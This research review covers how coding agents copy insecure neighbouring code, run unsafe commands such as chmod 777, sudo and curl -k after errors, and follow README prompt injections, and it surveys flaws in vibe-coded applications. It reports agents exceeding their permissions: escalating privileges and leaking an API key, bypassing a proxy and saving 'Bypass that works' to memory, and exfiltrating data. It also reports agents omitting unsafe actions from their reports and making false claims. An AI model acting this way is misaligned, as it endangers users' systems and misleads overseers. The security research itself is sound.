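Telling agents to follow the house style made them more sensitive to both secure and insecure existing code. With this instruction, GLM 5.3's decline beside insecure web applications doubled from 4.5 to 9.0 points. In the C and C++ projects, the gaps widened to between 39 and 55 points. Matching existing style is a normal request to make of a programmer, and the instruction contains nothing about security.

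In the web setting, the warning about existing bugs removed the decline for Claude Opus 5, made it smaller than under the style instruction for GLM 5.3, and didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code compared with the style instruction. Agents seem to have relied less on all existing code, without becoming much better at telling safe examples from unsafe ones.

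The security hint substantially improved web applications when there was no neighbouring code. In the C and C++ projects, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 42% to 68% beside insecure code, and to 100% beside secure code. With either the warning or the hint, every agent's rate was still between 11 and 32 points lower beside insecure code than beside secure code.

Results from other experiments differ on how much general advice helps. In Blain and Noiseux's test of models without tools, a security hint cut Mistral Large's rate of flagged programs by 12 points but raised Llama 3.3's by 2. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) compared advice at several levels of detail, using three coding agents that all ran the model Qwen3.6. It counted programs that worked but failed a security test.

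| Advice added to the task | Working but vulnerable |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| One-line security reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 of OWASP's secure coding principles | 24.2% |
| Only the principles relevant to the weakness | 23.3% |
| The relevant principle, rewritten for this kind of code | 16.7% |
| Advice written for the particular task | 6.9% |

Only the last two rows show a clear improvement over no advice. The published principles directly addressed the weakness in 19 of the 27 tasks, so the general advice failed even where it was relevant. The test focused on weaknesses that all three agents had introduced before, which may be why the reminder helped less here than in the experiment with neighbouring code. Task-specific advice works well, but whoever writes it has to know the likely flaw beforehand.

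A longer list of concrete requirements can reduce scanner findings across many tasks, but it can also lead agents to add more outside packages. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code and Codex each build 100 web applications twice, with and without a paragraph of requirements such as strong password hashing and secure session cookies. The paragraph cut scanner findings per application by about a third but roughly doubled the number of outside packages the applications declared, partly because agents added login systems to applications that had no users. Serious findings in the agents' own code fell by nearly half, but serious warnings about outside packages increased. None of the applications had insecure code beside them at the start, so the experiment doesn't test whether such a paragraph stops agents from copying insecure code.

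### Recognising a flaw and avoiding it

After three of the agents had written vulnerable code in the C and C++ projects, Sun and colleagues asked each one whether the code contained any bugs and, in a separate copy of the conversation, why it had written the code that way. They counted the first answer as correct only if it identified the specific flaw, and the second only if it said that the agent had followed other code with a similar flaw.

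| Answer | GLM 5.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the flaw | 69.7% | 64.2% | 75.8% | 69.9% |
| Cited similar flawed code | 75.8% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 76.5% |

The agents could usually find the flaw when asked, but they seldom warned the user without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about the flaw in its final message in 11.8% of vulnerable attempts, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 5.9%. The other three models never did.

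The review question suggests that there may be something to find, and this test, like Blain and Noiseux's similar one, included no safe code, so it could not reveal false alarms. A review after writing could still catch many of these flaws, though the agent would then have to repair them without breaking anything.

A model can think of the right precaution and then leave it out of its code. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model asked to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix chosen by the user. The model noted in its reasoning that the prefix must not contain `#` or `?`, but its code checked only for slashes and empty text. An attacker could therefore enter `evil.com#` and send the request to `evil.com`, because nothing after the `#` affects where the request goes. The model reread its draft, judged the check sufficient and delivered the code.

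Han and colleagues tested six models on two sets of tasks. When a model's reasoning mentioned security, between 5% and 61% of the working programs it wrote were still insecure. The researchers then scanned the code that models drafted while reasoning and inserted a warning that named any flaw the scanner found. On tasks where the models had been writing vulnerable code, the share of secure, working results rose from below 15% to between 73% and 98%. The scanner's rules had been adjusted to the test material, so it would probably find fewer flaws elsewhere, but the models were clearly able to act on a specific warning.

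Repairing a flaw once doesn't make an agent avoid it later. Guo and colleagues showed their agents the failing security tests, and the agents repaired the code 85.7% of the time. In a new session, these agents wrote the same class of flaw in 26.7% of runs, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure. Keeping the repair in the conversation helped with variants of the same task but not with other tasks prone to the same weakness. No agent saved a lesson for later sessions on its own.

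### Why a stated reason isn't proof

The 76.5% figure is weaker evidence that agents copied the flawed code than the comparison between projects, because it relies on the agents' explanations. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that a model explains its answer in a separate computation, after giving it. That computation may not use whatever caused the answer, and could instead construct a plausible story from the answer itself.

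An agent could therefore have written the OpenSC code from general knowledge, then cited the MyEID function because it was in the context and looked similar. It might also have learned the original code in training, since these are public projects. GLM 5.3's reasoning mentioned remembering the original code in 64% of runs.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations from 18 models helped other models predict how those 18 would answer similar questions. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, but 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong. For example, GPT-5.2 justified letting a car go straight on the principle of not actively intervening, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the genders of the people at risk. The questions were yes-or-no and covered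 subjects such as health and ethics, so the error rates may not apply to programming.

The evidence that neighbouring code causes flaws comes from experiments that changed that code. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 9 times in 100 beside secure code and 58 times beside insecure code. This evidence doesn't depend on the agent's explanations, which add a plausible account of how the flaws arise. The explanations would be stronger evidence if researchers also asked agents that had written safe code for their reasons, and checked whether the reasons changed with the surrounding project.

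### Whether copied flaws accumulate

Sun and colleagues argue that each copied flaw can become an example for the next contribution. A single mistake by an inexperienced developer or a weak model might spread through the work of much better agents. They tested only one round of writing, so the spread over later rounds is a prediction.

A flaw can influence another agent only if it stays in the project long enough for that agent to read it, and many do. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked 464,900 problems that AI tools had introduced into public projects and found 22.7% still present in the latest versions. These include ordinary quality problems as well as security flaws. Repeated revision can also introduce flaws even when the starting code contains no bad example. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025), models revised code ten times. Even with prompts that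 focused on security, only 27% of revisions made the code more secure overall, and later revisions often introduced subtler flaws.

But agents copy secure code too, which limits the spread. Suppose that the chance of a new flaw rises in a straight line with the share s of similar code that is already insecure. Treating every failed attempt as a flaw, GPT-5.6 Sol's results give:

chance of a new flaw = 0.09 + 0.49 × s

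New pieces of code are flawed 9% of the time when all the similar code is safe, and 58% of the time when all of it is flawed. A fully safe project therefore gets worse as code is added, while a fully flawed one improves. The flawed share, s, stops changing when s = 0.09 / (1 − 0.49), or about 18%. Under these assumptions, copying doubles the long-run share of flawed code from 9% to 18%, but doesn't make the whole project insecure.

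The number of flaws would still grow with the project, and an attacker may need only one. The straight line is also a guess, because the experiment compared only mostly secure with mostly insecure surrounding code. If agents copy the first example they find, or the one in the most prominent file, a single flaw could influence them much more than its share of the code would suggest.

The calculation also shows the value of repairing old code before giving an agent new work, since repairs remove existing flaws and make the agent's next contribution safer. In the web setting, agents wrote safer code when the neighbouring code was secure, even though they did not need to read it.

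### From project code to a web page

These results might also apply to documentation, because in both cases the agent reads an example in its context and can adapt it to the task. The neighbouring web applications were somewhat like example programs on a website, since they affected the agents without being part of what they were building. In earlier tests with retrieved documentation, vulnerable functions also led models to write more vulnerable code, and checked examples led to safer code. Sun and colleagues expect that an attacker who planted bad examples for agents to retrieve would exploit the same mechanism, but they didn't test this.

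The main difference is that a programmer has good reasons to make new code consistent with the rest of a project, but is not obliged to match a web page. Inconsistent code is harder to maintain, and a check may be missing deliberately because another part of the program already makes it. The style instruction increased copying without mentioning any particular example, which shows how strongly the expectation of consistency matters. An agent can take one line from a web page, ignore the rest, and compare it with other pages.

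A web page may have more influence than neighbouring code in other ways. An agent often opens one because it doesn't know how to do something or has hit an error, so it has less knowledge to weigh against the page. An official guide also gives instructions, whereas a neighbouring file is only an example of what someone did. An agent may have good reason to trust a vendor's instructions over its own guess about an unfamiliar product.

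Therefore, neither the 7.8-point nor the 35.4-point gap is a sound estimate for documentation. Researchers could test how much the expectation of consistency matters by giving agents the same task and the same unsafe snippet, once in a project file and once on a web page. Setup instructions would need a separate test, because an agent following them may run a command on the machine without adding any code to the project.

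## Experiments on the commands agents run

People can review an agent's code before using it, but a command takes effect as soon as the agent runs it. The agents in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* could usually find the flaws they had copied when asked afterwards, but a review at that point can't take back a password that an agent has already sent over an unchecked connection.

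### Commands that make an error go away

On Linux, a file has separate permissions for its owner, for a group of users and for everyone else. Each set is written as one digit, the sum of 4 for reading, 2 for writing and 1 for running. The command `chmod 777 report.txt` therefore lets every account on the machine read, change and run the file. It is a familiar forum answer to "Permission denied" because it works whichever permission was missing. A narrower fix requires knowing who needs access. For example, `chmod 640` lets the owner read and change the file, lets the group only read it and gives everyone else no access.

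`sudo` runs a command with administrator rights, which override ordinary file permissions. People get used to typing it because it clears permission errors without their having to find the cause, and because many installation steps do need it. Any mistake in a command run with `sudo` can affect the whole machine.

`curl -k` downloads a file without checking the server's certificate, like `verify=False` in Python. It is popular because it works whatever is wrong with the certificate, and even official pages offer similar remedies. GitHub's help page on network errors in Copilot recommends installing the missing certificate, but also lists setting the editor to ignore certificate errors. Docker advises companies whose proxy inspects web traffic to add the proxy's certificate to the machine and, where needed, to each container, which is safer but takes more work than adding `-k` to a command.

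An agent can also pick up these habits from its user. *AgentTrap* (2026), a test of add-on packages for agents, includes standing notes written for an imaginary programmer with unsafe preferences. The notes recommend `verify=False` for certificate errors, `sudo` without asking, `chmod 777`, and piping downloaded scripts into the shell. One line reads "if it runs, it's correct". The notes are invented, so they don't show how common such habits are, but many agents read a file of this kind at the start of every session.

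### Ordinary errors with no attacker

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a simple task goes wrong. The researchers gave agents tasks such as summarising a file or analysing data at a web address, then simulated one of seven errors. The file might be missing or locked, or the website might return "404 Not Found" or "429 Too Many Requests". The researchers planted no instructions for the agents to find.

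The researchers tested four agent systems, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions, using eight models in total. They also ran a smaller trial of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. In 1,297 of the 2,000 runs with an error (65%), the agent showed at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity. Agents left about half of these behaviours out of their final reports. When no error occurred, they completed the same tasks with almost no measured harm.

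The 65% covers much more than dangerous commands. The 13 kinds of behaviour include searching a website for hidden files, emailing its owner and making false claims about the result. The published counts for the runs with GPT-5 include 1,108 behaviours, of which 174, about one in six, belong to the three kinds closest to the commands above.

The criteria are also strict. Checking whether `sudo` is available counts as medium severity. Telling the user the contents of a protected file counts as disclosing private data, even though the user had asked for them. A language model labelled the runs. Its labels seem reliable, since human experts agreed with 96.5% of them in a check of 260 behaviours, but it is more debatable whether every labelled behaviour was unsafe.

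These are the GPT-5 counts for the three kinds:

| Behaviour | Error | Runs per agent | Claw Code | Codex | HAL | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened connection security | Missing page (404) | 120 | 37 | 3 | 4 | 26 |
| | Partial page | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Rate limit (429) | 18 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Changed permissions | Permission denied | 18 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| | Protected file | 18 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
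| Raised privileges | Permission denied | 18 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 14 |
| | Protected file | 18 | 10 | 11 | 7 | 16 |

The counts include plans and failed attempts. Judging by the success rates for all 13 kinds together, between 45% and 70% of the recorded behaviours succeeded, depending on the agent system.

Every system in the table used the same model, but Magentic-One raised or tried to raise its privileges in 30 cases over 36 runs, and HAL did so in 8. Claw Code weakened connection security 51 times in 156 runs, and Codex did so 5 times. The tools and instructions around the model must therefore strongly influence whether it uses such commands.

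Administrator rights were also an unusually easy way around the two file errors, because the researchers had let the agents use `sudo` without a password. Some users would regard that as permission to use it. In one run, a user asked GPT-5.4 in Magentic-One for a single value from a protected file. When it was refused access, the agent went far beyond the request. It searched the machine, confirmed that it had full administrator rights, and printed all the environment variables. These included the requested value and the researchers' own OpenAI access key.

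When a file was locked, agents more often suggested an unsafe step to the user than took one themselves. In the 72 permission-denied runs, Jha and colleagues recorded 42 cases of unsafe advice, which includes suggestions to run `chmod` or restart as administrator, 22 cases of raised privileges and 8 of changed permissions. Following such advice has much the same result as following a careless forum answer.

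### Why skipping the certificate check can't restore a page

Over HTTPS, a program checks the server's certificate before requesting a page, so a program that receives a 404, meaning the page is missing, has already got past the certificate check. `-k` changes only what the program does with the certificate, so the server receives the same request and sends the same 404.

A rate limit works similarly. The server counts requests, often by network address or account, and refuses further ones for a while. A request with `-k` counts like any other. Jha and colleagues' category also includes switching from HTTPS to unencrypted HTTP. A server could in principle respond differently over HTTP, but this is unlikely, and anyone on the network could read or alter the reply.

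Even so, 94 of the 95 cases of weakened connection security came from runs with a missing page or a rate limit. A published example suggests why. An agent's download failed the certificate check, so the agent turned the check off with `-k`. This got past the certificate error, but the server then returned a 429, the error for too many requests, and the task was still blocked. The agent kept `-k` in later commands, disguised itself as an ordinary browser, tried unencrypted HTTP and finally emailed the site's owner.

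The researchers' own setup probably caused that certificate error. They simulated web errors with mitmproxy, which intercepts encrypted traffic and presents its own certificates. According to mitmproxy's *About Certificates*, a browser won't trust those certificates until someone installs mitmproxy's certificate authority. The agents were in the same position as the programmers whose company laptops were behind Zscaler.

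Some programs in the test seem to have had the right certificate. In another run, an agent found settings that pointed to mitmproxy's certificate files. But programs look for trusted certificates in different places. In *Fix ERR_CERT_AUTHORITY_INVALID error python clients get while proxying. Mitmproxy*, 4l1fe describes Python requests that failed behind the proxy while other programs worked.

The table fits this explanation. The partial pages also came through the proxy, yet agents weakened connection security in only one of those 72 runs, so certificate errors can't have blocked every first download. More likely, the first tool worked, and some agents met a certificate error only after a 404 or 429 led them to try another way to fetch the page. Jha and colleagues don't report how many of the 95 cases followed a certificate error, so this remains a guess. The counts do show that agents are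 willing to turn the check off, though they would probably do so less often on a network without an intercepting proxy.

### Whether agents learned these remedies from public text

An agent that responds to "Permission denied" by running `chmod` is doing what a forum post might suggest. The model almost certainly learned about the command from some text, but that text could be the official manual rather than a forum post. *Agent Meltdowns* doesn't establish the stronger claim that agents choose unsafe remedies because careless answers to the same errors are so common. Jha and colleagues didn't trace any behaviour to training data or change what the models had learned.

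The rival explanation is that agents try whatever might finish the task, which common tests reward. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a collection of about 7,400 cases for measuring when coding agents overstep their limits, criticises earlier tests for focusing on whether the agent completes the task. Such tests don't penalise an agent for making a private file public along the way.

The trial with Claude Code supports this explanation more directly. The researchers ran the same tasks 40 times normally and 40 times in `/goal` mode, which makes the agent keep going. Unsafe behaviours rose from 39 to 52, and the number that succeeded rose from 26 to 35. The model and its training were the same, so persistence alone probably caused the increase. However, the sample is small, and the counts include all kinds of unsafe behaviour.

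In one of the `/goal` runs, the agent stopped and noted that the proxy was blocking a site. After the mode prompted it to continue, it found a way around the proxy and saved the method in its memory file under the words "Bypass that works". A later session could read that note as advice, so agents can evidently write insecure advice for themselves as well as read it. Jha and colleagues didn't test whether a later session would follow the note.

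Newer and larger OpenAI models also weakened connection security more often, and GPT-5 generally did so more often when it spent more effort on reasoning. Both trends are consistent with persistence as the explanation, since an agent that tries more remedies will reach more unsafe ones. They are only weak evidence against the explanation that models learned the commands from forums, because a more capable model may also remember more commands.

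Reports from real use show a similar pattern. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined 547 incidents that users reported on GitHub. When agents failed at complex tasks, they mostly resorted to unauthorised changes and deception. People are more likely to report a dramatic failure than an agent that quietly gave up, so this sample can't show how often either happens.

The two explanations can both be right. Pressure to finish may keep the agent trying, while public text gives it things to try. To separate them, researchers could invent a tool with an unsafe option and a safer fix, both described only in its manual. Models could not have learned from forums to use the unsafe option, because the tool didn't exist during their training. If agents used it as readily as `curl -k`, there would be little need to explain their behaviour by habits learned from forums.

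### Harmful instructions in README files

A README is the file that introduces a software project and usually explains how to install it. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents carry out harmful instructions that an attacker has placed in a README. The experiments used 500 README files from real projects and an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7. In the conditions where the attack worked best, the agent sent private data to an outside server in up to 85% of runs.

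The researchers also gave such files to four other models in a simulation, where complying meant calling a function that would have leaked data. Compliance rates ranged from 46% to 79%. All these models are old by late-2026 standards, so current agents may well resist more often.

People did no better at noticing the instructions. None of 15 readers identified them as suspicious, but the researchers had asked the readers to improve the text's clarity and hadn't mentioned security. Automatic detectors couldn't find the instructions reliably without also flagging too many harmless files.

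This is only indirect evidence about careless documentation, because an attacker chooses the wording and placement to get the instruction carried out, while a careless author is only trying to help with the installation. Agents might follow the careless step even more readily, because it fits the user's request and helps complete it. But much careless documentation contains no unsafe command and just fails to mention a dangerous default. Tests of whether agents follow instructions can't measure the effect of that omission.

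The README experiments show that agents may check little before they act. In one example from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus read a README carefully, then ran the project's setup script without opening it. Neither tested model displayed the script first in any run. The researchers had planted the danger, but an agent that doesn't open a script would also miss a careless `chmod 777` inside it, or services left exposed by a vendor's installation files.

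### Agents following ordinary installation guides

No published experiment seems to have compared agents given ordinary guides containing known unsafe steps with agents given corrected guides. The closest is *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt* (Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman, 2025), in which five models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of Claude, attempted 93 real software setup tasks. The researchers analysed more than 12,000 of the agents' actions and found at least one insecure action in 21% of the runs, though the models varied considerably.

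If each model attempted each task once, a run averaged about 26 actions, so the share of individual actions that were insecure could be much lower than 21%. But one exposed password or open port can be enough for an attacker. The 21% figure also doesn't separate cases where an agent copied an unsafe step from a guide, tried its own fix after an error, or had no safe way to complete the task.

Setup work deserves this attention because fixing bugs and setting up or configuring software together accounted for more than 65% of the incident reports collected for *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*. Requests for setup or configuration led to 90 cases of an agent breaking its instructions or limits and 65 destructive operations. Agents may do these jobs more often than others, and the reports can't show how many installations went well.

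Users seldom ask for a check that would reveal an insecure installation. In Bagmar and Saraf's experiment, the standard request was to install a project's dependencies and confirm that the main module could be imported. An installation can pass that test with every permission open. Researchers studying the effect of careless guides would have to inspect the finished system, for example by trying to log in from another machine without a password.

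## Surveys of software that agents have built

Researchers chose the tasks in the experiments, often ones where a mistake was likely. Other researchers have examined applications that are publicly accessible online to find out whether the same mistakes reach the public. Most of these applications come from "vibe coding". *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a February 2025 post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy about accepting AI-written code with little inspection. Many people now use the term for building any software mainly by describing it in ordinary language.

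### Two hundred applications on the open web

The most detailed survey is *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* by Deng, Fan and Meng (2026). They searched GitHub for traces of two popular tools, Claude Code and Lovable (a service that turns a description into a working application). Projects that use Claude Code usually contain a `.claude` folder, and web pages built with Lovable name Lovable as their author. The search found 74,800 projects, and 38,078 remained after the researchers removed tutorials and projects that were very small, very large or poorly documented.

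They then kept a project only if an AI tool had made its first commit (a saved change), at least 90% of its commits carried an AI tool's mark, and at least 90% of its lines of code came from those marked commits. This left 9,041 applications, 96% of them for the web. Of the web applications, 984 had a working public address, and the researchers picked 200 of these at random.

Two coding agents, each with two different sets of security instructions, audited every application and produced 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates and removing flaws that AI hadn't introduced left 2,125 suspected flaws. Another agent checked whether outside input could reach each one and tried to build a harmless attack on the live site. Two of the researchers then reviewed the 1,287 that remained and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable. About 44% of the 2,125 failed these checks. Two outside experts audited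 20 applications without seeing the results and found nothing that the agents had missed.

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw, and half of those had six or more. The researchers rated 66% of the flaws high or critical. The most common problem was broken access control, which lets people see or do things that the application should reserve for others. It affected 64% of the applications, and about four-fifths of these flaws were high or critical.

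There are no comparable rates for human-written software. Deng and colleagues list industry figures beside their own, including broken access control in 3.74% of applications, but warn that the scope and methods differ too much for a direct comparison. A website that an amateur wrote by hand might do just as badly under four audits.

### Which flaws resemble public examples

Two of the researchers read the code, history and comments behind each flaw and sorted the flaws into eight causes.

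| Cause | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A security rule that nobody stated | 658 (55.5%) | A page displays outside text without making it safe, which allows cross-site scripting |
| A design meant for a demonstration | 174 (14.7%) | Secret tokens are "encrypted" with base64, which anyone can reverse |
| Protection added in only some places | 110 (9.3%) | A new access check leaves 11 older functions open |
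| A repair that weakens security | 100 (8.4%) | A login with a fixed password gets round an authentication error |
| A step left to the user | 72 (6.1%) | The user publishes backup files containing customer records |
| Unfinished work | 50 (4.2%) | A login page never checks the password |
| An invented technical detail | 13 (1.1%) | The code calls an encryption function that doesn't exist |
| An unsafe instruction | 9 (0.8%) | The project's notes tell the agent to hide an access key with a Caesar cipher |

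Repairs that weaken security most closely resemble careless forum advice. Deng and colleagues mention failed cross-site requests as one trigger. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's replies unless the other site permits it. A developer who sees this error can permit every site with the wildcard `*`, which clears the error whichever site was blocked, much as `chmod 777` clears a file access error whichever permission was missing. The survey doesn't include a count of applications that used the wildcard. Deng and colleagues did find placeholder passwords, both in workarounds like the fixed login and where users had never replaced a default.

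Path traversal, the flaw in the 2010 file server, also turns up in AI-built software. A scan of seven early prototypes, described in *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), reported this flaw along with passwords written into the code and missing login checks.

Copying is a poor explanation for some of the other flaws. An agent that protects new functions but forgets 11 old ones has lost track of its own project. The Caesar cipher came from the project's instructions, and a function that doesn't exist can't have come from a working example. These three causes account for 132 flaws, or 11%. The largest group is harder to interpret, because "a rule that nobody stated" describes what the code lacks but not why. The model may have learned from examples that lacked the same check, or it may have built only what the user asked for.

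### Building the same features again

Deng and colleagues also tested what makes such flaws more or less likely. They chose 70 of them, restored each project to its state before the flaw, and asked an agent to build the same feature. They used eight setups, with three attempts at each task. The standard setup was a short, non-expert request to GPT-5.6 Terra, and the other seven each changed one thing.

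| Change to the standard setup | Attempts in which the flaw returned (of 210) |
|---|---|
| None | 54 (25.7%) |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 83 (39.5%) |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55 (26.2%) |
| Ask for well-structured code | 48 (22.9%) |
| Ask the agent to review its changes | 50 (23.8%) |
| Say the code must be ready for production | 23 (11.0%) |
| Add a package of security instructions | 25 (11.9%) |
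| Give detailed technical instructions | 96 (45.7%) |

The 25.7% doesn't show that models have improved, because the researchers chose only tasks that had gone wrong once, and some of those failures would have been bad luck that the same model might avoid on a second attempt. The differences between setups are more informative. Detailed instructions nearly doubled the rate, apparently because the agent followed them literally and used less judgement about security. The user's wording can therefore strongly affect whether a flaw appears, even when the requested feature is the same.

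Telling agents beforehand to review their code hardly helped. In the experiment with neighbouring code, however, agents could usually find their own flaws when someone asked afterwards, so a direct question about finished code may work better than a general instruction given in advance. In 90 of the 434 attempts where the flaw returned, the agent acknowledged the risk while working but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or comment.

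Under the standard setup, flaws that were first introduced as repairs recurred most often, in 13 of 27 attempts. This result is consistent with the tests in which agents tried unsafe commands after an error, but it comes from only nine tasks.

### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted wide attention in January 2026. Its founder said, "I didn't write a single line of code". On 31 January the security company Wiz told the founder that anyone could read and change the site's data. Wiz explains how in *Hacking Moltbook*.

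Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, which hosts databases that a web page can query directly. The page contains a public key that every visitor's browser receives. This is safe if the database uses row-level security, a set of rules that determine which rows each visitor can read or change. Moltbook had no effective rules. Wiz used the public key to request the names and access keys of the site's agents, and the database returned them. The database exposed 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, some of which contained keys to users' OpenAI accounts.

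Two Supabase defaults made this easy. First, as Supabase (2026) explains, any new table in the database's standard area was reachable through the web, and anonymous visitors had permission to read, add, change and delete its rows. Second, row-level security, which could still block them, was on only for some tables. According to the documentation page Supabase's *Securing your API*, it was on by default for tables created in the company's dashboard, but not for those created with SQL, the standard database language. The page then explained how to turn it on. In SQL, this takes one line per table:

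```sql
alter table public.agents enable row level security;
```

With that line and no further rules, anonymous visitors would have received no rows. Unlike Apache Pinot's installation guide, the documentation disclosed the unsafe default, but someone still had to read the page and act on it.

Wiz traced the exposure to a single setting but didn't publish a record of the agent's work. If the agent created the tables with SQL, as coding agents often do, it may have left the default unchanged. It could also have turned the protection off to clear an error. The first explanation is more likely, but there isn't enough public evidence to confirm it.

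The repair took several rounds over about three hours. After the first fixes blocked access to sensitive tables, Wiz could still edit public posts, so an attacker could have planted instructions for the agents that read them.

Supabase has since changed the first default, so that new tables are unreachable through the web until someone grants access. Older tables keep the access they had. Supabase explained that people used to review each new table, whereas agents and scripts now create many tables without review. It began applying the change to new projects on 30 May 2026 and set 30 October as the date for existing ones.

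A program that tries to use a new table without a grant gets a "permission denied" error, with a hint containing the command that would allow access. Supabase expects agents to use the hint to correct themselves. But if an anonymous visitor's request caused the error, the suggested command lets anonymous visitors read the table, and row-level security has to be set separately. An agent that runs only the suggested command could make a private table public again. The newer guide, Supabase's *Row Level Security*, tells developers to set grants and row-level security together and test the result.

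### How many other databases were open

Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that the company had found the same exposure as Moltbook's in many other vibe-coded applications. The cause can differ. Palmer (2025), in *CVE-2025-48757*, reported that applications built with Lovable could have row-level rules that allowed more access than intended. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, Lovable disputes that this is a flaw in its product, on the grounds that customers accept responsibility for protecting their applications' data.

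The security company Crissy Field later examined 159,041 Lovable applications from a public web archive. *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that 34,545 used Supabase and that 24,664 of those sent database records to the browser without a login. That isn't necessarily a leak, since a shop has to send its product list to every visitor. A classifier flagged about 4,000 applications, or about 12% of those using Supabase, as exposing sensitive data such as passport images and private messages. Ganglani gives the figure as 15.9%, which fits as a share of the 24,664 that sent records without a login.

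Another security company, UpGuard, looked at Supabase users in general. It checked about 300,000 websites and found 16,326 databases (roughly 5% of the number of sites) with tables that anyone could read, of which 9,104 (roughly 3%) held personal data, according to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*. Loupia (2026) reports in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* that UpGuard blames applications designed by coding agents. To support that claim, UpGuard would need to show that hand-written applications on Supabase are exposed less often.

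The rate depends on what researchers search for. A third company, Red Access, found 380,000 public applications and other items made with tools from four companies, including Lovable and Replit. About 5,000, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data (Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026)). Like Microsoft's estimate for MCP servers, these figures measure exposure, not its cause.

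### Changes by agents and by people

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes) that five coding agents made to popular GitHub projects. It identified 1,293 of them, about 4%, as related to security. Most of these added tests, tightened configuration, improved error handling or did similar supporting work, so agents also strengthen existing software. Maintainers took longer over the security-related requests than over the agents' other requests and accepted a smaller share of them.

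Maintainers seem to accept agents' pull requests in general only modestly less often than people's. Siddiq and colleagues cite a study of 157 projects in which maintainers accepted 83.8% of pull requests made with Claude Code and 91.0% of those from people. The shares they merged without revision were closer, at 54.9% and 58.5%.

A reviewer can approve a flaw or reject safe code for being too long, so acceptance doesn't measure security. No published study seems to have compared how often agents and people introduce new flaws into the same projects, so it is unproven that agents do worse than people in real projects, or that they do just as well. Unlike many vibe-coded applications, these projects also had maintainers who could catch mistakes.

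### Why the same flaw can have several causes

If a survey finds a customer table without row-level security, researchers can't determine the cause from the finished table alone. It could be the model's training, a page the model read, an unchanged default, the application builder's template, or a user's request for a page that works without a login.

Code comments and project history sometimes narrow down the cause of a flaw, as with the Caesar cipher. Deng and colleagues found only nine flaws caused by unsafe instructions, but they couldn't count cases where the instruction hadn't survived in the project. Requests that users typed into a chat usually leave no trace in the project, so the true number is probably higher. To identify the other causes, researchers would need the full session record, including the pages the agent opened and the template it started from. Even that record wouldn't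 show what the model had learned in training.

Published applications aren't a random sample either. Deng and colleagues could study only open-source projects with a public address and marks left by two tools. Their 90% rule also excluded projects where people had written much of the code, and those projects may have had more human review. UpGuard found its sites through two lists of websites, which may miss small private tools. The rates for AI-built software as a whole could therefore be higher or lower than these studies found.

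Researchers could test how much Supabase's old default contributed to leaks by comparing applications that the same builder produced shortly before and after Supabase changed it. If far fewer of the later applications exposed private tables, many of the earlier leaks probably would not have happened without the old default. The comparison could still mislead, because Supabase introduced the change gradually and the builders may have revised their own templates at the same time.
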